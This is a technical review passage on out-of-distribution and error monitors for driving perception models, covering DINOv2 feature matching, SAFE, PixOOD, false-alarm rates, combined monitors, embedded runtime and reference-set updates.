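$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\ \ge\ L\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad L>0$$

A monitor that relies on the perception model's own features can miss that model's errors. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023) use such a monitor to check each box drawn by an object detector trained on driving images. In two of their examples, the detector labels an airplane as a car or truck and the monitor accepts the label. They explain that an unfamiliar object can have features similar to those of a known class.

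DINOv2 would have a better chance of flagging the airplane. A detector trained on road scenes never has to tell aircraft from trucks, whereas DINOv2 was pretrained on a much wider range of images. If its features separate aircraft from trucks, the airplane will be far from every vehicle in the reference set. This is only a plausible prediction, because Wilson and colleagues didn't test a separate encoder, and frozen encoders also fail to separate some classes. CLIP, for example, confused aircraft variants.

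### Errors on familiar scenes

The novelty score depends only on the camera image and the reference set. Replacing the perception model with one that labels every pixel as road would not change the score. A separate monitor therefore can't detect a failure that comes from the perception model alone.

A monitor can miss failures caused by scarce labels. Suppose the training images include three people in wheelchairs, and the same images serve as the reference set. One similar stored patch is enough to give a new wheelchair a low nearest-neighbour novelty score, but the perception model may need many more examples to label it correctly. A score based on a single Gaussian might flag the wheelchair because it is rare, but it would flag it just as often after the perception model had learned to recognise it.

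The perception model can also be unusually sensitive to small image changes that barely affect the frozen features. SAFE uses this sensitivity by reading the perception model's own layers instead of those of a separate monitor. In a detector with a ResNet-50 encoder, it reads four layers that combine a residual connection with batch normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between images. Batch normalisation rescales activations by their mean and spread in the training data. If a channel normally has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, an activation of 8 becomes 6 and stands out.

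For each box the detector draws, SAFE combines the features inside the box from all four layers into one vector. A small network learns to distinguish these vectors from those of slightly altered copies of the same images:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the detector's loss and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. Each pixel's value changes by a small step in the direction that increases this detector's loss. The monitor thus learns what the detector's features look like when an input disturbs the detector, without examples of unfamiliar objects.

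Wilson and colleagues tested SAFE on a detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, using everyday photographs from OpenImages as the unfamiliar data. At a threshold that accepts 95% of detections of familiar objects, SAFE wrongly accepts 16% of detections of unfamiliar ones. On the same type of detector, a nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepts 45% and a Mahalanobis score 60%.

A monitor with access to the perception model's internals still needs to use the right layers. On a detector trained on everyday photographs, the error rate is 20% with SAFE's four layers, 27% with all 60 convolutional layers, and 69% on average with a single layer chosen at random.

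These tests measure only the detection of unfamiliar objects, so they don't show that SAFE catches the mistakes on familiar objects that a separate monitor misses. SAFE also can't score an object that the detector fails to box. Frozen patch features might still reveal an unboxed crate, but both monitors would probably miss an unboxed, ordinary-looking pedestrian.

### Familiar objects in misleading places

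A car can also fail when every object in view is familiar. Teslas have braked for stop signs pictured on billboards, and one mistook traffic lights carried by a truck for working signals. Ronecker and colleagues test whether DINOv2 can flag such cases in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*. Some of their scenes, all from the driving simulator CARLA, imitate these two incidents, and others contain objects that don't belong on a road, such as robots.

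Their reference set consists of images from nominal drives, which the car is known to handle safely. DINOv2 divides each image into 256 patches. Write $e^{(j)}$ for the feature of patch $j$ in a new image and $e_i^{(k)}$ for patch $k$ of stored image $i$. The paper's formula for the novelty score is

$$s=-\max_i\,\max_{j,k}\ \cos\!\big(e^{(j)},e_i^{(k)}\big)$$

As printed, this keeps only the best-matching pair of patches. If one patch of ordinary road has a similarity of 0.98 to a stored patch, the whole frame scores −0.98 and looks familiar, even if an elephant fills the rest of it. Locating an anomaly requires a separate score for each patch:

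$$s_j=-\max_{i,k}\ \cos\!\big(e^{(j)},e_i^{(k)}\big)$$

The road patch still scores −0.98, but an elephant patch whose best match has a similarity of 0.45 scores −0.45. With a threshold of −0.6, the monitor flags only the elephant patch. The paper's heat maps show scores that vary within one image, so its experiments presumably used this version.

Ronecker and colleagues describe setting the threshold from the scores of normal images. When they score an image, they leave out all images from the same drive, because consecutive frames are so similar that the threshold would otherwise be too low. They also say they determined the thresholds empirically, so the results may partly reflect tuning.

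A second version of the monitor compares objects instead of patches. The OWLv2 detector finds objects, SAM 2 (a later version of Segment Anything) outlines them, and the monitor averages the DINOv2 features inside each outline. Both versions can filter out small flagged regions. For comparison, Ronecker and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to judge the same scenes.

An anomaly counts as detected only if the overlap between the flagged and true regions is at least 0.3. A normal frame counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags anything in it. GPT-4o doesn't outline regions, so the overlap rule presumably didn't apply to it. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

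| Method | Unfamiliar objects | Traffic lights on trucks | Stop signs on billboards | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 57%, 48% | 37%, 55% | 4%, 41% | 36%, 49% |
| Patches, filtered | 57%, 33% | 37%, 38% | 4%, 33% | 36%, 36% |
| Objects | 31%, 23% | 47%, 27% | 6%, 28% | 37%, 27% |
| Objects, filtered | 37%, 18% | 54%, 17% | 17%, 11% | 44%, 17% |
| GPT-4o | 62%, 8% | 30%, 6% | 12%, 3% | 33%, 3% |

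Patch matching detects 57% of the unfamiliar objects but only 4% of the stop signs on billboards. Billboards also appear in the nominal drives, so the parts of these scenes have close matches even though their combination is misleading. The 37% detection rate for traffic lights may be too high, because the monitor sometimes flagged only the Cybertruck carrying them, a vehicle absent from the reference set. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that patch matching responds mainly to visual novelty. This also explains many of the false alarms, which often come from uncommon plants or buildings.

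Object masks raise the detection rate for traffic lights carried on a truck from 37% to 47%, because one mask can include both the truck and the lights. For unfamiliar objects, masks lower the rate from 57% to 31%. Averaging over an object probably dilutes its strangest parts, and overlapping detections from OWLv2 can cause SAM 2 to split an object into fragments.

Filtering reduces false alarms in every group. It also raises the object version's overall detection rate from 37% to 44%, even though it only removes flagged pixels. The overlap rule can explain this increase. Suppose the true region has 100 pixels and the monitor flags 60 of them, along with 110 pixels elsewhere. The overlap is 60/210 ≈ 0.29, so the detection doesn't count. Removing 50 of the stray pixels raises the overlap to 60/160 ≈ 0.38, which is enough for the detection to count.

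Ronecker and colleagues consider the filtered object version comparable to GPT-4o, with an F1 of 0.51 against 0.47, but the object version's false-alarm rate is almost six times as high. If 1% of frames were anomalous, about 1 in 10 of GPT-4o's alarms would be correct, compared with 1 in 40 for the object version. GPT-4o missed most of the misleading scenes, and in one case described a billboard's stop sign as a safety reminder. Ronecker and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these results are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

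The study doesn't run a perception model on the scenes, so we can't tell which of the missed anomalies would have made the car brake. But the billboard results show that a separate encoder can miss a hazard because all of the hazard's parts are familiar.

### When both networks use DINOv2

A monitor may share more failures with the perception model if both use the same encoder. Suppose the perception model is a frozen DINOv2 with a trained output layer, and DINOv2 gives a patch of a crate and a stored patch of wall identical features. The output layer then has to give both patches the same label, and the crate patch's nearest-neighbour distance is 0. Changing the output layer or the distance formula can't fix this. The monitor can still catch errors that arise after the encoder, such as a confident label for a feature far from all the training features.

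DINOv2 is already common in research on driving segmentation. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) reports a mean overlap of 84.2% on Cityscapes with a DINOv2 encoder, and 84.8% for another segmentation model with an adapted version of DINOv2. *Rein++* (2025) compares five foundation models, including DINOv2, for segmenting unfamiliar streets. Hölle and colleagues describe the DINOv2 features in their pixel monitor as coming from the segmentation model's backbone, which implies a shared encoder.

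Developers also have little reason to retrain all of DINOv2's weights. *Leveraging Depth and Language for Open-Vocabulary Domain-Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trains models on video game images and tests how well they segment three datasets of real street images. The average overlap is 61.1% with frozen DINOv2 and 61.7% with full retraining. Adding small trainable modules works better than either, reaching up to 67.7%, but a developer who prefers the simplest option could keep DINOv2 frozen and so use exactly the same encoder as the monitor.

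The evidence is more mixed for end-to-end planners, which turn camera images into a planned path with one network. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) builds its planner on the smallest DINOv2 model. The planner scores 93.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes on which human drivers score 94.8, and 94.6 with extra simulated training data. But Kirby and colleagues say that other recent planners rely mostly on convolutional encoders. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), for example, uses a ResNet-34.

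A DINOv2 monitor may share some weaknesses with some newer planners that use DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, though the two encoders' features are not identical. *The Constant Eye* (2026) replaces the encoders of three planners with a frozen DINOv3, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) uses a frozen DINOv3 to encode past and future frames. One reason to freeze the encoder is that it already performs well without changes. *DINOv3* (2025) reports matching the best segmentation result on ADE20K, a general scene dataset, with a frozen encoder.

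A perception model can also learn from a foundation model without containing its weights. *DriveZero* (2026) trains one driving encoder to imitate several foundation models and then discards them. If DINOv2 were one of those models, the new encoder might copy some of DINOv2's blind spots. A buyer who inspected only the finished network wouldn't know that DINOv2 had been used to train it.

Shared failures are less likely when the car's encoder has been retrained or adapted, because it then differs from the public version. *DA-WAM* (2026) compares frozen and retrained versions of V-JEPA 2.1, a different foundation model, in a planner. Retraining improves the driving score for all four model sizes, by 1.9 to 6.4 points. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) notes that driving systems with language models commonly adapt the encoder to driving data before freezing it.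 The driving scores don't show how much the encoder's blind spots change.

DINOv2 isn't always the best encoder for driving. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) reports scores of 87.2 for DINOv2, about 89 for DINOv3 and 90.5 for an encoder trained with depth information, all with the same planner. These are research systems, so the results don't show how many cars on the road use DINOv2. A team building a monitor should ask the supplier which encoder the perception model uses and which models it learned from. Choosing a different model family for the monitor is sensible, but Gottschalk and colleagues' results are a reason to still measure the failures that both models miss. Khan and Krawczyk (2025) successfully attack DINOv2-based detectors in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, which suggests that public encoder weights may also make it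 easier to evade a monitor deliberately.

### Combining two kinds of monitor

Since a separate encoder and a monitor inside the perception model have different weaknesses, an engineer could use both and raise an alarm if either does. The combination misses a failure only if both monitors miss it. If their false-alarm rates are $F_1$ and $F_2$, and both raise a false alarm on a share $F_{12}$ of normal frames, the combined rate is

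$$F_{\text{either}}=F_1+F_2-F_{12}$$

With two monitors at 5% each, this is between 5% and 10%.

The results of Keser and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much combining two monitors would help on driving frames. GradNorm, which uses the segmentation model's gradients, misses 6% of frames in dense synthetic fog and 94% of those with synthetic objects. A flow on DINOv2 ViT-L features misses 70% and 63%. If an alarm from either monitor counted, the pair would miss at most 6% of the foggy frames. For the synthetic objects, the two miss rates add up to 157%, so the pair would miss at least 57% of the frames and at most 63%. Adding GradNorm to DINOv2 would therefore cut the miss rate by at least 64 percentage points in fog, but by at most 6 points for the objects.

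These estimates are for detecting novelty, not perception errors. Combining methods also isn't always worthwhile. Grounding DINO with a flow misses none of the same foggy frames and only 2% of those with synthetic objects, so it outperforms the combination and doesn't need GradNorm.

A fair test also has to compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose an internal monitor catches 60% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate, and adding a separate encoder raises detection to 70% but false alarms to 9%. If the internal monitor alone would catch 72% with its threshold lowered to give the same 9% false-alarm rate, the second encoder isn't worth adding.

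False alarms can make the car less safe as well as less available. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's safety gain as the difference it makes to the safety of the whole system, which can be negative. For example, if the car brakes hard at every alarm, a rule that acts on either of two alarms could cause more collisions than it prevents.

Dario and colleagues tested a combination of three monitors on aircraft landing images. It stopped about half of the failures but rejected 41% of the images. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) recreated several realistic failures in a driving simulator and monitored Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They represented the monitoring problem as a graph and used rules, probabilities or a trained model to detect failures and identify which part failed. A similar method could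 treat a novelty alarm that occurs alone differently from one that coincides with low confidence from the perception model.

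## Can such a monitor run in a car without constant false alarms?

At full resolution, the Cityscapes training images give about 31.7 million patch features, which fill 130 GB. PixOOD's 19,000 prototypes need only about 78 MB.

Prototypes also reduce the computation needed for the search. Comparing every patch of a new full-resolution frame with all 31.7 million features takes about 350 trillion multiplications, but only 0.2 trillion with the prototypes. An approximate search over the full set of features could take fewer multiplications, but the car would still have to store them all.

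A frame monitor doesn't have this problem, because it stores only one feature per image, or about 12 MB in total. Averaging a frame's similarity over all reference images takes only about 3 million multiplications, while even the smallest DINOv2 encoder needs several billion for a 224-pixel image. The encoder therefore accounts for almost all of the monitor's computation, although Keser and colleagues consider the averaging too slow for real-time use.

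Compressing familiar patches into prototypes can leave out rare ones. While fitting the prototypes, Vojíř and colleagues move any prototype that represents less than half of an equal share of its class's patches. With 1,000 prototypes per class, that limit is 0.05% of the class's patches. If 200 of a million car patches show a taxi sign, a prototype that represents only those patches will probably be moved, and later taxi signs may cause false alarms. Every class has the same number of prototypes, so the method protects rare classes better than rare appearances within a class. These losses barely change average precision because the affected patches cover so few pixels.

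### Speed and energy

The original PixOOD is far too slow for a car. Vojíř and colleagues report that it takes 4.7 seconds to process an image of about 2,000 × 1,000 pixels, or 1.2 seconds without the finer feature grid. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, a study from July 2026, uses DINOv2's small ViT-S encoder instead of ViT-L and shrinks images to 640 pixels on the longer side. Even with these changes, the original code runs at only 4.26 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer for vehicles and robots, while the study's target is 25.

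Most of the processing time went to computing the likelihood-ratio score, not to running the encoder. For every frame, the original code copied data from the graphics processor to the main processor, scored the classes one after another and copied the results back. Moving this step to the graphics processor cut the time per frame by almost three quarters, from 234.7 to 62.1 milliseconds.

The score for a class depends only on a logit and a distance, so the researchers compute it in advance for a 200 × 200 grid of these pairs. In the car, the final version interpolates between the grid values instead of computing the ratio. The researchers also compile the whole pipeline for the graphics processor and run DINOv2 with 16-bit numbers, reaching 75 frames a second on the Orin and 182 on a desktop RTX 4060.

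On the Orin, each frame takes 13.3 milliseconds and 0.44 joules. At 25 frames a second, the monitor would use a third of the available time and about 11 watts, ignoring idle power. The desktop card uses 0.56 joules per frame, but this measurement covers the whole graphics board, while the Orin's covers only the chip's graphics supply. The timings leave out image loading and normalisation, and a car would also have to run its perception model.

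DINOv3 is slower in this pipeline, at 46 frames a second on the Orin, because it was numerically unstable with 16-bit numbers and had to use 32-bit ones. When both models use 32-bit numbers, DINOv3 is slightly faster than DINOv2 (21.7 against 25.6 milliseconds per frame) but less accurate on the road region of Lost and Found (78.86% AP against 87.46%). These accuracies were measured on full-resolution images, so they don't measure the monitor's accuracy at 75 frames a second. Resizing an image to 640 pixels wide shrinks a 40-pixel-wide obstacle to 12.5 pixels, which is less than the width of one DINOv2 patch.

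Frame monitors can also be fast. Keser and colleagues timed their encoders on an A40, a data-centre graphics card. DINOv2's ViT-S processed 53 images a second, ViT-L 48 and ViT-G 35, while Grounding DINO's Swin-T processed 27 and Swin-B 16. They suggest checking only every few frames if this is too slow.

The reported inputs are full-resolution Cityscapes images, but the DINOv2 encoders must have worked on much smaller versions. ViT-G has about 1.1 billion weights and applies nearly all of them to every patch. Processing 35 full-resolution images a second would take about 800 trillion operations a second, several times the A40's peak of roughly 150 trillion. With 224-pixel inputs, it would take about 20 trillion.

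Grounding DINO's Swin-B backbone has less than a tenth of ViT-G's weights but runs at half its speed, which suggests that Grounding DINO received larger images. The published speeds may therefore not hold if an engineer increases the input size to make small obstacles visible.

### False alarms outside the road

A fast monitor is of little use if it flags ordinary scenery. Most road-obstacle benchmarks score only the road region, but a camera also captures trees, buildings and sky. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* therefore scores Lost and Found on both the road region and the whole image. With DINOv2, AP falls from 87.46% on the road region to 0.20% on the whole image, and FPR95 rises from 1.81% to 70.49%.

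AP falls partly because obstacles make up a smaller share of the whole image than of the road region. Suppose the road region is a quarter of the image and obstacles cover 0.4% of it, or 0.1% of the whole image. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, flagging 1.81% of normal pixels gives a precision of 17% in the road region. The same rate across the whole image would give 5%, solely because obstacles are rarer there. At the actual whole-image rate of 70.49%, precision is about 0.13%.

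FPR95 is a share of the normal pixels, so it doesn't depend on how rare the obstacles are. It rises because the added pixels, which are outside the road region, are much harder for this monitor. If the road region contains a quarter of the normal pixels and the obstacles are the same in both tests, the monitor flags about 93% of the normal pixels outside that region.

The likely explanation is that the study counted only road and sidewalk as familiar. Its formula takes the best value over all classes, but its results resemble those of Vojíř and colleagues' version that uses just these two. On the Lost and Found images in Fishyscapes, that version has an FPR95 of 0.54% in the road region and 59.42% over the whole image. Their joint model, which covers all 19 classes, has 4.84% over the whole image. If so, the AP of 0.20% comes from using a road test on trees and sky, and doesn't show that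 frozen features fail in general.

Even a false-positive rate of 4.84% means wrongly flagging about 100,000 normal pixels in an image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. A threshold that caught fewer obstacle pixels would also flag fewer normal ones.

Limiting the road test to the road region would avoid these alarms, but using the perception model to find that region is risky. If the model labels a crate as wall, a mask made from its road and sidewalk pixels will leave the crate out, and the monitor will miss the error it should detect. Filling holes in the mask would help with a crate surrounded by road, but not with one at the road's edge. A map or a depth sensor could give a more independent estimate of the road region.

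The railway tests in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* avoid this problem by scoring every pixel. They use OSDaR-AR, 1,800 frames of real railway scenes with artificial obstacles. The classifier and prototypes were fitted to RailSem19, a railway dataset with its own 19 classes. The table also gives speeds on the Orin for the two smaller sizes, the only ones timed.

| Encoder and longer image side | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) | Frames a second |
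|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 640 pixels | 39.51 | 37.43 | 75.1 |
| DINOv2, 896 pixels | 46.77 | 31.63 | 35.5 |
| DINOv2, 1,792 pixels | 43.62 | 30.07 | – |
| DINOv3, 640 pixels | 10.60 | 56.42 | 46.0 |
| DINOv3, 896 pixels | 24.88 | 45.63 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3, 1,792 pixels | 56.75 | 29.77 | – |

At its fastest setting, the monitor has to flag 37% of normal pixels to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. That many false positives would make it unusable as a direct alarm, though a train could brake for an obstacle after detecting only part of it.

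The researchers attribute DINOv3's poor results on small images to its larger patches, which are 16 pixels across instead of 14. That can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 does better even with fewer patches. DINOv2 reaches 39.51% AP at 640 pixels, with 45 patches along the longer side, while DINOv3 reaches only 24.88% at 896 pixels, with 56. A team replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 should therefore test both at the image size the car will use.

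### From error rates to alarms

The frame benchmark's usual threshold would also cause constant alarms. It flags 5% of familiar frames, or 75 a minute at 25 frames a second, before any smoothing over time.

Smoothing greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. The chance of three given consecutive frames all being flagged would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so such a run would start about once every five minutes. But consecutive frames look almost the same, and an unusual building can keep the score high for as long as it is in view. If the 75 flagged frames come from one three-second stretch, a rule that requires three flagged frames in a row still raises an alarm every minute.

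Smoothing also delays real alarms. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 1.7 metres during three frames and 5.6 metres during ten. A longer window removes more false alarms, but it can hide an obstacle that is visible only briefly.

The usual test set is too small to set a stricter threshold instead. At 25 frames a second, one false flag an hour is 1 in 90,000 frames. Even if the monitor flagged none of the 500 Cityscapes validation images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or nine frames a minute. Showing a rate below 1 in 90,000 would take about 270,000 independent familiar frames without a false flag. Neighbouring frames are too similar to count as independent, so a team would need long drives on many different roads.

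Patch scores need even lower error rates. If PixOOD's joint model rejects 5% of familiar patches, it flags about 530 of the 10,658 patches in an average full-resolution frame. If any single flagged patch could trigger an alarm, the alarm would sound constantly. The monitor therefore has to sound an alarm only for a group of flagged patches, and the team has to count alarms per hour after grouping.

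The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Keser and colleagues mention handing over to a driver, stopping safely, or consulting a slower but more accurate model. It may be practical to run a second model on 75 extra frames a minute, but not to ask the driver to take over that often.

### Keeping the reference set up to date

In their main tests, Keser and colleagues use the perception model's own training images as the reference set. If that model was trained on rain and night scenes, the reference set must include them too, or the monitor will flag conditions that the model may handle well.

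When the car enters a new city, adding local images to the monitor's reference set reduces false alarms but doesn't improve the perception model. If the model fails on local tram tracks, adding images of those tracks can stop the monitor from flagging the failure. The team should test the perception model on the new images before adding them.

Fitting the monitor to local images may not be enough to prevent constant false alarms. The joint model of Vojíř and colleagues was tested on the static part of the Indian ISSU benchmark, with thresholds set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. It flagged 50.0% of normal pixels when fitted to Cityscapes and 28.6% when fitted to Indian images. Vojíř and colleagues attribute the high rates on this benchmark to its cluttered scenes.

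How much work an update takes depends on the score. A nearest-neighbour score only requires adding the new features. A mean is as easy to update but may not shift enough. Adding 300 images from a new city to 2,975 old ones moves the mean only 9% of the way towards the new city's average, so the monitor may still flag its streets as novel. PixOOD needs pixel labels for the new images. At the scale of Cityscapes, fitting its 1,000 prototypes per class takes 17 hours on a data-centre graphics card. Retraining its classifier takes another 18 hours.

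Updating the reference set can also make the monitor miss hazards. If a new image contains an unnoticed crate, the monitor may miss similar crates because they now have a close neighbour in the set. PixOOD is less vulnerable because such a small group of patches is unlikely to keep a prototype. Adding features can reduce nearest-neighbour distances but never increase them, so with a fixed threshold the monitor will flag fewer frames as the set grows, including fewer with real hazards. After each update, the team has to reset the threshold and repeat the tests with novel objects.

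Retraining the perception model leaves the stored features valid, but the reference set, which defines what counts as familiar, may still need to change. If the new version was trained on images of Indian streets, the team should add those images to the set. If it no longer trains on some of the old data, the team should consider removing that data.

The stored features become invalid if the encoder or input size changes, and sometimes if the software changes. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, one way of compiling the attention layers with 16-bit numbers on the Orin produced outputs with almost no similarity to the correct ones, although the weights were the same. If the reference set was computed on another machine, such a fault could make every frame look novel. The team should compute the reference features with the same compiled encoder that runs in the car, and keep the original images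 so that it can recompute the features later.
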